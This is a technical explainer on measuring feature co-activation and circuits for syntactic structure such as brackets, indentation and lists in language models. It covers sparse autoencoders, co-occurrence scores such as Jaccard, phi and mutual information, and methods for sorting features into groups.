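# Feature co-activation and circuits for syntactic structure in language models

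## What features, co-activation and circuits are

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the numbers inside such a network produce its predictions. Brackets, quotes, indentation, lists and line breaks are useful to study because they follow rules that a researcher can state exactly. Researchers have found internal signals, called features, that respond to such structure, and many of these features fire on the same stretches of text. This doesn't show that the features work together, which is harder to establish.

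### How a transformer processes a few lines of code

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Before the network does anything, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, or bits of punctuation and spacing. Take this Python function, which prints the area of each rectangle in a list:

```python
def areas(sizes):
    for w, h in sizes:
        print("area:", w * h)
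```

Many tokenizers merge a run of spaces into one token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that a single token can then show how far a line is indented. The model therefore needs very little computation to work out the indentation, but tokenization gives it no similar help with nested brackets.

The model turns each token into a vector, which starts the token's residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output back in. Later layers can read what an early layer wrote unless a layer in between cancels it by writing the negative. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token.

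Each layer has two parts. The first is attention, which moves information between tokens using several parallel heads. At each token, a head multiplies the stream by learned matrices to produce three vectors called the query, key and value. It takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of that token and of each earlier one. A softmax function turns the results into weights that sum to one, which determine how much the head reads from each token. The head then uses these weights to sum the values, which carry the information being moved. It multiplies the sum by another matrix and adds the result to the current token's stream.

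In the snippet, the correct token after the final `h` is a closing bracket. An attention head whose queries match the keys of opening brackets could carry forward the fact that `print(` is still open. It would also match the bracket in `def areas(`, which closed two lines earlier, so distinguishing the two would require information from earlier layers.

The second part of a layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one token at a time. It projects the stream onto a larger set of neurons, passes each through a nonlinear function such as ReLU (which sets negative numbers to zero), and projects the result back. The MLP can combine facts that attention has gathered, for instance that a string is open and that a double quote opened it. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of most of their analysis because they had been much less successful at understanding them.

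### Why single neurons are hard to read

Examining neurons one by one to find what each responds to mostly fails, because a single neuron often responds to several different things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer transformer that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are not unusual. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues in which neurons of a small language model fired on 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

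The leading explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than a network has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) produced it in tiny networks with synthetic data. The network compresses a vector x of many features into fewer dimensions, h = Wx, and then reconstructs it approximately as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). With two dimensions and five features that are always active, the network keeps the two most important features and drops the rest. When each feature is zero most of the time, the network stores extra features along directions that are not quite at right angles, so each feature shows up faintly when others are active. A negative bias b, followed by the ReLU, can clip these faint signals to zero. The benefit of storing extra features outweighs the interference as long as few features are active at once.

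Syntactic features often occur together. An indented line in a Python file, for example, tends to appear with brackets, colons and variable names. Elhage and colleagues studied this kind of co-occurrence in toy networks by making sets of features switch on together. The networks gave these features orthogonal directions when there was room and placed them side by side when there was less. In the tightest case, they merged a pair a and b into the single direction (a + b)/√2. Large models may not do exactly the same, but if they do something similar, one direction may represent two properties of code that nearly always occur together.

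Neurons can be mixed even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues ruled superposition out by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons still came out mixed. They explain why with a toy case in which a model has one neuron and sees four equally common contexts, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires for only one context, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the mixed neuron. Because of this result, they stopped trying to build models with clean neurons and decomposed ordinary trained models instead.

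### Sparse autoencoders

If an activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a large stock, one can search for the stock. Mathematicians call this sparse dictionary learning. Two groups applied it to language models in parallel in 2023, Bricken and colleagues and the team behind *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), and both used a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small network with two steps. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a number for each feature i:

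fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the direction that the encoder looks for and bᵢ sets a threshold. The feature fires when fᵢ(x) is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the features that fired:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where c is a constant and dᵢ is the decoder vector of feature i, the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. In the version of Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, training minimises the average over many tokens of

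L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the SAE could reduce the penalty without making its activations sparser, by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to match. A common alternative drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest activations on each token.

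Feature dictionaries vary widely in size. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic released in March 2024. On average, fewer than 300 features in each dictionary were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained.

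Work on circuits often uses two methods related to the SAE. A transcoder takes the activations at one point in the network and reconstructs the output of a later point, so its features describe the computation between those points. A crosscoder learns one shared dictionary for several layers. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) see earlier sparse coding across all the layers of a transformer as a precedent for this idea.

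Researchers disagree about how far to trust these tools. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) review two large evaluations in which simple baselines beat SAEs at detecting a concept named in advance. In one of the two, baselines also did better at steering a model towards such a concept. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAEs a lower priority after results of this kind. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are still good at finding concepts that nobody specified beforehand. If so, SAEs suit a search for unexpected groups of features, but a researcher who only wants to read off bracket depth may do better with a plain linear classifier on the raw activations.

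### What counts as syntactic structure

The term "syntactic structure" covers three different things. One is the formal syntax of code. At the end of a code snippet, a model has to keep track of what is still open (for example, a round bracket but no longer a string) and how deeply it is nested (for example, inside a loop inside a function). A simple count is enough for brackets of one type, but not for mixed types. After `f(a[{`, the brackets must close in the order `}])`, so the model needs to track the order in which they opened as well as how many are open.

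Document layout differs in that a model must track how far along the text is. The text may be at the third item of a list, in the fourth column of a table, or 60 characters into a line in a file whose lines break near 80. A feature that is only on or off represents these quantities badly.

Grammar, the remaining sense, mostly concerns which words must agree. In "the keys to the cabinet are missing", the verb agrees with "keys" rather than the nearer "cabinet". In models slightly larger than their main examples, Elhage and colleagues often saw attention heads that copy a mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and conjugate verbs.

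Feature categories can overlap. Python indentation, for example, is both visual layout and syntax. A feature that fires on the eight spaces before `print` could be tracking either. To find out which, one would have to test it on indented prose or on a language where indentation is optional.

### From single features to groups

Anthropic's dictionary work first reported features for code and markup one at a time. Its 2023 one-layer model had a feature for base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits) and one for the character `<` in HTML. Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues found features for individual syntax elements in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Displayed together on Python code, these features look like the syntax colouring in a code editor. Some also fired on Java, but not on a more distant language such as Haskell. Other features fired on a given position in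 a list, whatever the item was. They did not fire on the first line, probably because nothing marks the text as a list until the second.

Single features turned out to be an awkward unit of analysis. The 2023 dictionary had a feature for Arabic script that did not fire on several instances of the prefix "al-", where a second Arabic feature fired instead, so neither feature alone describes how the model handles Arabic. A wider dictionary also tends to divide one feature into several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. For example, a single base64 feature in a dictionary of 512 features became three in a dictionary of 4,096. And when a dictionary has millions of features, nobody can read the whole list. Researchers therefore began to ask which features belong together, and the easiest evidence to gather is which ones fire together.

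### Firing together and working together

Two features co-activate if they fire on the same token, or in the same stretch of text, more often than they would by chance. This is a correlation. Calling a set of connected parts a circuit makes the causal claim that they compute a behaviour through those connections, so that interfering with one part predictably changes what comes after it.

Two features from one SAE can co-activate strongly even though neither affects the other. In an imaginary example, feature A fires on runs of eight spaces, feature B fires at the start of a line inside a Python function, and both fire on the token before `print`. In a sample of 1,000 tokens, each fires 100 times and they fire together on 90 tokens, compared with about 10 if they fired independently. This co-activation comes entirely from the text, in which long indents and function bodies go together. If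 a researcher removes either feature, the model still computes the other exactly as before.

Features in the same layer cannot influence each other within one pass through the model, on the same token or a later one, because a layer's activations depend only on the layers before it. If A and B share a layer, they can at most influence the same things later in the model. They might both raise the probability of `print`, in which case they could be parts of one circuit without any connection between them. They might also have no effect at all.

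In a circuit for the same line, an early-layer feature might fire on the colon that ends the `for` line, an attention head might carry its signal to the line break, and a later-layer feature might fire there and make eight spaces the most likely next token. If removing the first feature weakens the second and lowers the probability of eight spaces, and putting it back restores both, that is evidence that the features are connected. A token-by-token count of co-activation would miss this connection because the two features fire on different tokens. Such a count can also link features that have no causal connection.

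Features can also influence each other through the tokens a model generates. Bricken and colleagues found two features that together produce names such as `ARRAY_MAX_VALUE`. One fires on the capitals and the other on the underscores, and each helps make the next token likely to be the kind that activates the other. A set of four features does the same for HTML tags. Bricken and colleagues write that such assemblies, which work through the model's output, "aren't circuits in the conventional sense". When the model reads text that it didn't write, the same features still fire in alternation, but without this influence.

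Researchers can test a single feature's causal effect directly by changing its value. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet fires on misspelt variable names, division by zero and other mistakes in code, but not on typing errors in English prose. This pattern is only a correlation. To test causation, Templeton and colleagues forced the feature to a high value on correct code, and the model produced a false error message. When they forced it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output that the code would have given without the bug.

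How strongly a feature fires is a poor guide to such effects. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and removed each active feature in turn, to see how far the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" fell. Only three of the ten features that fired most strongly were among the ten whose removal mattered most. The feature for the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team, was one of the five most important but only the 70th most active. A quick estimate of each feature's effect, calculated from gradients, picked out eight of the ten whose removal mattered most. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and it concerns facts, not syntax. Attribution graphs, which came later, apply the same kind of estimate to the links between features.

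## Measuring whether two features fire together

Any co-activation score depends on which model and layer a researcher studies, which dictionary of features they use, what text they run through the model, how strongly a feature must fire to count, and how close together two firings must be. Different choices can produce very different results. In 2024, two teams studied layer 12 of the same small model, Google's Gemma 2 2B. One team counted features that fired on the same token and found small groups tied to particular words, while the other counted features that fired within the same 256 tokens and found groups tied to kinds of document.

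### Model, layer and dictionary

Training a dictionary takes a lot of compute, so most researchers pick a model that already has a public one. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the main collections. The table below draws on that comparison and on the documentation of the newer collections.

| Collection | Models | Where the SAEs attach | Width | Which features fire |
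|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream, attention outputs, MLP outputs | 32K, 128K | The K strongest on each token |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | Residual stream, attention outputs, MLP outputs | 16K and wider | Those above a learned threshold |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | Residual stream, attention outputs, MLP outputs | 16K to 1M | Those above a learned threshold |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3, Qwen3.5 | Residual stream | 32K to 128K | The 50 or 100 strongest on each token |

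The last two are the natural starting points for new work in 2026. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters and includes transcoders for circuit work. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven models, including some that route each token through only part of the network. Google still offers the original Gemma Scope, which remains useful because many published co-activation results used it. There are also SAEs for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, trained by He and colleagues, but in June 2026 the team had only promised to release the weights "in the coming months".

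The last column of the table matters because two dictionaries for the same model may show different features co-activating, depending on their design. In a dictionary that keeps the K strongest features, a feature can drop out because K others fired more strongly. With a learned threshold for each feature (an activation function called JumpReLU), the number of active features can vary from token to token. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes an SAE that picks features one at a time, each to account for what the earlier picks left over. Its dictionary can hold features that point in almost the same direction, as long as they do not fire on the same input.

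Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* model card generally recommends a width of 64K or 256K features. Co-activation tends to weaken as dictionaries get wider, so scores from different widths are not directly comparable. Wider dictionaries also take more computation to analyse. A dictionary with 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, and one with 262,144 has about 34 billion. A program doesn't need to store every possible pair, only those that occur, and a token with 50 active features adds just 1,225.

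The right layer to search depends on the kind of structure. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, 2025) studied frequently firing features in all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. Features that track a token's position in its sentence or paragraph were prominent before layer 10. Features that raise or lower the probability of all next tokens starting with a given letter became common only at the last layer. A search for layout features should therefore include early layers, while features that raise the probability of a particular closing bracket are more likely to appear in late layers.

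Some researchers now doubt that a dictionary is needed. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for unreadable neurons in an early image model, and that most neurons in modern language models have one main job. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also treat MLP neurons as units that a person can describe concisely. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers Cammarata's essay a solid contribution but "in some ways overstated". If the claim holds up, the measures below apply to neurons too, but a researcher would have to count large positive and large negative values separately, since neurons in these models can take both.

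### The corpus

In a corpus that mixes code, markup and prose, two features can fire together more often than expected by chance just because both fire on the same kind of text. Suppose that features C and D each fire on 10 per cent of code tokens, independently of each other, and never fire elsewhere. If a tenth of the corpus is code, each feature fires on 1 per cent of all tokens, so they would be expected to fire together by chance on 0.01 per cent. They fire together on 0.1 per cent, ten times as often. If half the corpus is code, they fire together only twice as often as expected. The excess disappears when only code tokens are counted, because the features fire independently there.

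The simplest remedy is to count co-activations separately in code, markup and prose, and to report how much of each the corpus contains. This is easy when the corpus labels its sources. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) used The Pile, a public corpus that labels each document with the subset it came from. For work on syntax, splitting the code by language is also worthwhile, because indentation and brackets occur together in different patterns in Python and C.

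The text used to train the dictionary also matters. He et al. trained their SAEs on educational web pages from FineWeb-Edu, which makes their data easy to check. Training on these pages may also leave the dictionary with few features for rare programming constructs. According to their comparison, Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope were trained on proprietary data, so outsiders cannot check how much code that data contains.

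### When a feature counts as firing

An SAE gives each feature a strength, so counting how often it fires requires a threshold for treating it as active. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom (2024) counted a feature in GPT-2 Small as active only when its strength exceeded 1.5, to reduce noise. Li and colleagues used a threshold of 1 for Gemma 2 2B. These thresholds don't carry over to other models or dictionaries, because activation scales differ. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) uses a separate threshold for each feature, which is more flexible.

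A low threshold counts weak activations that may mean little, but a high one can remove real information. In Gemma 2 2B, Clarke and colleagues found one feature for "some of" and another for "all of" that both fire on intermediate phrases. The phrase tends to be "many of" when the "some of" feature is stronger and "almost all of" when the "all of" feature is stronger. A threshold between the two strengths would remove the weaker feature, and with it the evidence that the phrase lies in between. Repeating the count at a few thresholds shows whether a link between features depends on the threshold.

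### How close together the firings must be

Clarke and colleagues counted two features as firing together only if they fired on the same token. This method detects properties that hold at one point in the text. In the line `print("area:", w * h)`, for example, a feature for being inside a string and a feature for being inside a function call could both fire on `area`. The groups Clarke and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B are similarly local. One fires on the "of" in phrases such as "one of" and "all of", and another fires on the possessive "'s" and separates people from objects. Same-token counting misses relations between distant tokens, such as the one between an opening bracket and its closing bracket.

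Li and colleagues instead divided each document into blocks of 256 tokens and counted two features as firing together if both fired anywhere in the same block. They took at most 1,024 tokens from each of 50,000 documents, or at most 200,000 blocks in total. They wanted to find features that fire in the same document, whether or not they fire on the same token.

Counting which features share a block picks out document type, because features scattered at random across tokens appear in most blocks. Such a feature fires at least once in 72 per cent of blocks if it fires on 0.5 per cent of tokens, and in more than 99 per cent if it fires on 2 per cent. We therefore learn little from two of them sharing a block. Features concentrated in certain documents vary most between blocks. A feature for Python keywords may fire dozens of times in a program and never in a parliamentary transcript, so it will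 share blocks with almost any other feature specific to programs. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found one large group for code and mathematics, but we cannot tell from their counts which features inside it handle brackets and which handle indentation.

Researchers can also count co-occurrence over units larger than a token but smaller than a block. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs*, which works on textbooks, marks a feature as present in a sentence if its strongest activation there passes the threshold. It then combines sentences into paragraphs, subchapters and chapters and counts co-occurrence at each level. Lines, statements and functions would be natural equivalents in code. To look for bracket pairs, a researcher could count how often one feature fires within a fixed number of tokens after another.

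### Turning counts into a score

Whatever the window, the result for each pair of features is a table of four numbers. In an invented sample of 100,000 tokens, feature A fires inside code blocks and feature B fires on indentation:

| | B fires | B does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fires | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| A does not fire | 100 | 97,900 | 98,000 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

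Write n₁₁ for the tokens on which both fire, n₁₀ for A alone, n₀₁ for B alone and n₀₀ for neither. Let N be the number of tokens, and let n_A and n_B be the total firings of each feature. If A and B were independent, the expected number of joint firings would be

N × (n_A / N) × (n_B / N) = 100,000 × 0.02 × 0.005 = 10

The two features fired together 400 times, 40 times as often as they would if they were independent. Clarke and colleagues made this comparison across whole dictionaries. Many pairs fired together much less often than independence predicts, and a smaller number fired together more often.

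The ratio of observed to expected is easy to understand but unreliable for rare features. Two features that each fire five times in 100,000 tokens, and fire together once, have a ratio of 4,000 because of a single token. Researchers therefore usually use one of the standard coefficients instead. The next table gives their values for A and B, for an independent pair with the same frequencies, and for an independent pair in which each feature fires on 40 per cent of all tokens.

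| Measure | Formula | A and B | Independent, same frequencies | Independent, 40% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | n₁₁ / (n₁₁ + n₁₀ + n₀₁) | 0.19 | 0.004 | 0.25 |
| Dice | 2n₁₁ / (n_A + n_B) | 0.32 | 0.008 | 0.40 |
| Overlap | n₁₁ / min(n_A, n_B) | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Simple matching | (n₁₁ + n₀₀) / N | 0.983 | 0.975 | 0.52 |
| Phi | (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(n_A (N − n_A) n_B (N − n_B)) | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |

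**Jaccard** is the number of tokens where both features fire divided by the number where at least one does. It is high only when two features fire on nearly the same tokens, so it is good for finding near-duplicates. A difference in how often the features fire also limits the score. Because B fires a quarter as often as A, their Jaccard score could not exceed 0.25 even if B fired only in code. Clarke and colleagues chose Jaccard because a few features were active on very many tokens, and raw counts would have linked those features to everything else.

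**Dice** counts the joint firings twice, so its values are higher, but it always ranks pairs in the same order as Jaccard. The choice between them matters only if a later step uses the size of the scores.

**Overlap** is the share of the rarer feature's firings that occur where the more common feature also fires. The value of 0.80 correctly suggests that indentation occurs mostly inside code blocks. Overlap is the right measure for nested properties, such as a string inside a function call. It is misleading when one feature fires very often. For example, any rare feature has an overlap of about 0.40 with an unrelated feature that fires on 40 per cent of tokens.

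**Simple matching** counts every token on which neither feature fires as a match. Nearly all tokens in sparse data are of this kind, so A and B score 0.983, while an independent pair with the same frequencies scores 0.975. Because these scores are so close, simple matching is a poor choice for SAE features.

**Phi** compares how often two features fire together with how often they would if they were independent. It is zero when the two rates match and negative when the features fire together less often than expected. In the last column of the table, Jaccard and Dice score an unrelated pair higher than A and B, while phi gives it zero. Phi is therefore the safest default for a general search. Like Jaccard, it can't reach 1 when the features' frequencies differ. Even if A fired all 500 times that B did, phi would be only 0.50. Reporting overlap alongside phi shows whether a middling phi arises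 because one feature fires only when the other does.

Li and colleagues tested all five measures on the same data. They grouped the features by co-activation and by the direction of their decoder vectors, then checked how well the two groupings agreed. Phi gave the best agreement. This result supports phi only if features that fire together should point in similar directions, which is plausible but not guaranteed. The choice of measure mattered less for the broadest division, since every measure recovered the group for code and mathematics.

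### Using activation strength

Counts discard how strongly each feature fires. The Pearson correlation keeps this information. If a_t and b_t are the strengths of two features on token t, and ā and b̄ are their averages, it is

r = Σ_t (a_t − ā)(b_t − b̄) / √( Σ_t (a_t − ā)² × Σ_t (b_t − b̄)² )

Phi is the Pearson correlation computed with each activation strength replaced by 1 if the feature fires and 0 if it doesn't. The Pearson correlation on the original strengths suits features that represent a quantity, such as nesting depth or position in a line, but a few very strong activations can dominate it.

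The correlation r, calculated over all tokens, can hide how two features relate when both are active. On tokens where the "some of" and "all of" features both fire, one tends to be strong when the other is weak. Their correlation across a whole corpus may still be positive, because both are zero on almost every token and rise above zero on some of the same ones. Calculating r once over all tokens and once over only the tokens where both fire shows the difference.

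A single matrix product can measure co-activation for every pair of features. *From Flat to Hierarchical* puts the activations in a matrix Z, with a row for each input and a column for each feature, and computes ZᵀZ. If Z contains only ones and zeros, each off-diagonal entry is the number of inputs on which both features fire, and each diagonal entry is the number on which one feature fires. These counts and the total number of inputs, N, are enough to fill in every two-by-two table. If Z contains activation strengths, each off-diagonal entry depends on both how often and how strongly the two features fire together, and converting it to a Pearson correlation also requires each feature's mean and variance.

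Related features can still score low on any of these measures. In layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, Clarke and colleagues found a group of features for the number words from "two" to "ten", but the feature for "one" was not in it. They trained a linear classifier to detect number words, and the "one" feature matched the classifier's direction better than the features in the group did, although it rarely fired alongside them. They suspect feature absorption, in which a specific feature fires in place of others that would normally fire on the same input. The SAEs of Gemma Scope 2 use Matryoshka training, which tends to reduce this problem.

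### Special tokens

Most models receive a few tokens that are not part of the text, such as markers for the beginning and end of a sequence and padding that extends short texts to a standard length. Some features fire strongly on these markers for reasons unrelated to what they respond to elsewhere. Because the markers recur in every sequence, these features repeatedly fire together.

Beginning markers can greatly inflate the Jaccard score. Cutting 100,000 tokens into sequences of 1,024 gives about 98 markers. Suppose two unrelated features both fire on every marker and each also fires on 50 scattered tokens. Their Jaccard score is 98/198, or 0.49, well above the score for code and indentation. Without the markers, it is close to zero.

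Clarke and colleagues ran into this problem in Gemma 2 2B. The beginning marker created such strong links that their procedure set a very high threshold for keeping any link, which would have removed genuine ones. GPT-2 Small did not have the problem because its SAEs were trained on data without the marker. To fix it, they ignored all padding, beginning and end markers when counting both single and joint firings. Block counting also requires excluding these markers before deciding which features are present, since otherwise the first block of every sequence contains all the marker features.

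### Dense features

Most SAE features fire rarely, but some fire on more than a tenth of all tokens. These dense features overlap with almost every other feature, and they may fire in every 256-token block, which makes phi undefined because its denominator is zero. Deleting them would avoid these problems, and many researchers already suspected that they were a fault of SAE training.

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense features come from the model or from the training of the SAE, using layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the directions of an SAE's dense features from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned far fewer dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of rarer features, the new SAE learned dense features again. The results were the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features. The density therefore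 seems to come from the model and not from the training of the SAE.

They then looked for what the dense features carry, and several of the answers bear directly on structure:

- Position features track the distance from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole input. When the researchers inserted extra line breaks purely as formatting, the paragraph features were unaffected, which suggests that they follow real paragraphs and not the newline character.
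- Word-class features in early layers distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words such as "the" and "in".
- Alphabet features in the last layer promote or suppress next tokens that begin with a particular letter.
- Some features near the end of the model affect how spread out its predictions are. Removing one such pair changed the uncertainty of the output.
- Some features in the middle layers stay active over long runs of tokens and seem to follow the current topic, so that their meaning changes from one text to another.

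Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features, and they think some may be noisy mixtures of sparse ones. But deleting all the dense features would also remove signals that are relevant to studying layout. Clarke and colleagues found a similar hint in their data, where the features with the most links pointed in directions close to those the model uses to encode position.

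Dense features also tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, with each member covering one half of a single scale. For example, one feature might fire early in a sentence and the other late. Because the two almost never fire together, their Jaccard, Dice and overlap scores are close to zero, which makes them look unrelated. Their phi, however, is strongly negative. If each feature fires on 40 per cent of tokens and they never fire together, phi is −0.67. A strongly negative phi between two dense features is therefore a reason to check their decoder vectors and, if these are nearly opposite, to treat the pair as one quantity.

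Analysing dense features separately is safer than deleting them. For position features, Sun and colleagues projected the residual stream onto the decoder vector instead of using the SAE's own activation, because the direction may carry the position even when the feature is below its threshold. A researcher can correlate that projection with a measured property, such as the distance from the last line break, and then calculate the links among sparse features with and without the dense ones.

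## Sorting features into groups

Nobody can read 134 million pairwise scores, so researchers use the scores to sort features into groups. They can do this in several ways, and the same scores can produce different groups. An invented example with six features makes the differences easy to see. The features fire on technical documentation that mixes code with lists, and the researcher counts two features as firing together if both fire within the same few lines. Only six pairs have a Jaccard score above zero:

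| Pair | Jaccard score |
|---|---|
| code block, indentation | 0.50 |
| code block, colon at line end | 0.40 |
| indentation, colon at line end | 0.40 |
| bullet, list number | 0.40 |
| indentation, newline | 0.30 |
| bullet, newline | 0.28 |

No code feature fires with a list feature here. The newline feature is linked to both kinds because indented lines and bullets both follow a line break.

### Removing weak links

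Clarke and colleagues turned their Jaccard scores into a graph in which each feature is a point and each score is the strength of a link. Most features had many weak links at first. The researchers removed every link below a threshold and treated each piece that was still connected as a group. They found the threshold by binary search, raising it if the largest group had more than 200 features, lowering it otherwise, and halving the step each time.

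The six-feature example needs a smaller limit, say four features. A threshold of 0.50 leaves only the link between code block and indentation, so the search lowers it. At 0.25 every link remains and all six features form one group, which exceeds the limit. The search stops just above 0.28, where the link between bullet and newline disappears. One group then contains code block, indentation, colon and newline, and the other contains bullet and list number.

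With a limit of six or more, the search would have kept all the links and merged the code and list groups. The search puts two features in the same group if any path of links connects them, even if they never fire together. In a real dictionary, a few features like newline can join many otherwise separate groups.

Raising the threshold breaks such bridges, but it also removes weak links elsewhere. If bullet and list number had scored only 0.20, the search would have split them to separate code from lists. The beginning markers in Gemma 2 2B caused a similar problem on a larger scale until Clarke and colleagues excluded them.

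Most features end up with no links. In GPT-2 Small, Clarke and colleagues compared dictionaries of 768 to 49,152 features and found that groups shrank as the dictionary grew. The share of features in any group also fell, then levelled off. A wide dictionary may therefore yield few groups for brackets or lists even if a narrow one for the same layer yields several.

Clarke and colleagues then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, to each group. They collected text on which the group's features fired and described each token using only the strengths of those features. For the code group above, each token would have four numbers, which PCA would reduce to two or three for plotting. The plot can show whether the features mark separate cases or cover a continuous range. Counting the firings takes most of the computing time,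 since finding the connected pieces is fast.

Community detection is a common alternative to treating each connected piece as a group. It finds sets of features with more link strength among themselves than expected from their total link strength, so a single weak link between two sets doesn't merge them. *Analyzing how SAE features evolve across a forward pass* describes communities of GPT-2 features that span several layers, with Jaccard scores as links. The paper version, *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024), adds ablation checks, in which the links often, but not always, matched causal relationships.

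A more recent variant in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing whether one feature fired reduces uncertainty about the other. For features g and h it is

MI(g, h) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

where a and b are each 1 if the feature fired on a sample of text and 0 if it didn't, and the sum covers the four combinations. Dividing by √(H_g H_h), where H is each feature's entropy, corrects for differences in how unpredictable the features are. The procedure keeps the top 1 per cent of pairs, runs a community detection algorithm called Leiden, and discards communities of fewer than four features. This left 814 groups.

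Mutual information has a drawback for work on layout because it is high both for features that fire together and for features that fire together less often than chance predicts. Two dense features that each fire on 40 per cent of samples but never coincide have a normalised score of 0.43. The code and indentation features in the earlier 100,000-token example, which fired together 40 times as often as chance predicts, score 0.24. A researcher who wants only co-activation can first drop pairs with a negative phi.

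### Dividing the whole dictionary

Spectral clustering starts from the number of groups and divides the whole dictionary among them. For two groups, the common version looks for a division that makes the normalised cut small:

cut / vol(S) + cut / vol(T)

Here S and T are the two groups, the cut is the total strength of the links between them, and vol is the sum of the link strengths of every feature in a group, so links inside the group count twice. The denominators penalise lopsided divisions, such as splitting off a single feature with weak links. A large dictionary has too many possible divisions to check, so the algorithm calculates a few eigenvectors of a matrix built from the scores, uses them as coordinates for the features, and groups features that lie close together.

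In the six-feature example, putting newline with the code features cuts a link strength of 0.28 and gives 0.28/3.48 + 0.28/1.08 = 0.34. Putting it with the list features cuts a greater strength, 0.30, but gives a lower total, 0.30/2.90 + 0.30/1.66 = 0.28. Spectral clustering chooses the second division because its groups are closer in size, so newline moves from the code group to the list group even though the scores haven't changed.

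Line breaks matter to both code and lists, so the newline feature can be grouped with either. A feature whose group depends on the method is best set aside before grouping the rest. Without newline, both methods separate code from lists, and the threshold method no longer needs a well-chosen limit to do so.

Li and colleagues applied spectral clustering to their block counts for about 16,000 features from Gemma 2 2B. They split the features into two groups and then into three, and called the groups lobes. To find out what each lobe responded to, they ran 10,000 more documents through the model. For each block, they recorded which lobe had the largest share of its features firing, then tallied the results by document type.

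The main weakness of the procedure is that the researcher must choose the number of groups. Spectral clustering returns two lobes when set to two groups, even if the features don't naturally divide that way. It also assigns every feature to a lobe, including features that fit neither. In a dictionary of this size, two lobes hold thousands of features each, which is too coarse to answer a question about brackets. Using hundreds of groups gives finer divisions but may separate features that belong together.

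Memory is another limit. At four bytes per score, a full table of pairwise scores takes about 1 gigabyte for 16,384 features and about 17 gigabytes for 65,536.

### Grouping by direction

Researchers can also group features without running the model on any text, by comparing the features' decoder vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Li and colleagues found that lobes based on co-activation matched groups based on vector direction far better than chance. But at a finer scale, features that point in similar directions often fire on different tokens.

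Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, explain why an SAE may split one circular representation into many features. Suppose a model represents the day of the week as a position on a circle. Two features would be enough to describe the circle, but both would have to fire on most days, which the sparsity penalty discourages. A large dictionary tends to use many features instead, each covering a short arc. Neighbouring features then have similar decoder vectors, but a given day activates only a few of them. When Engels and colleagues tested an SAE with ten features on synthetic points from a circle, the features spread out around the circle and only some fired on each point.

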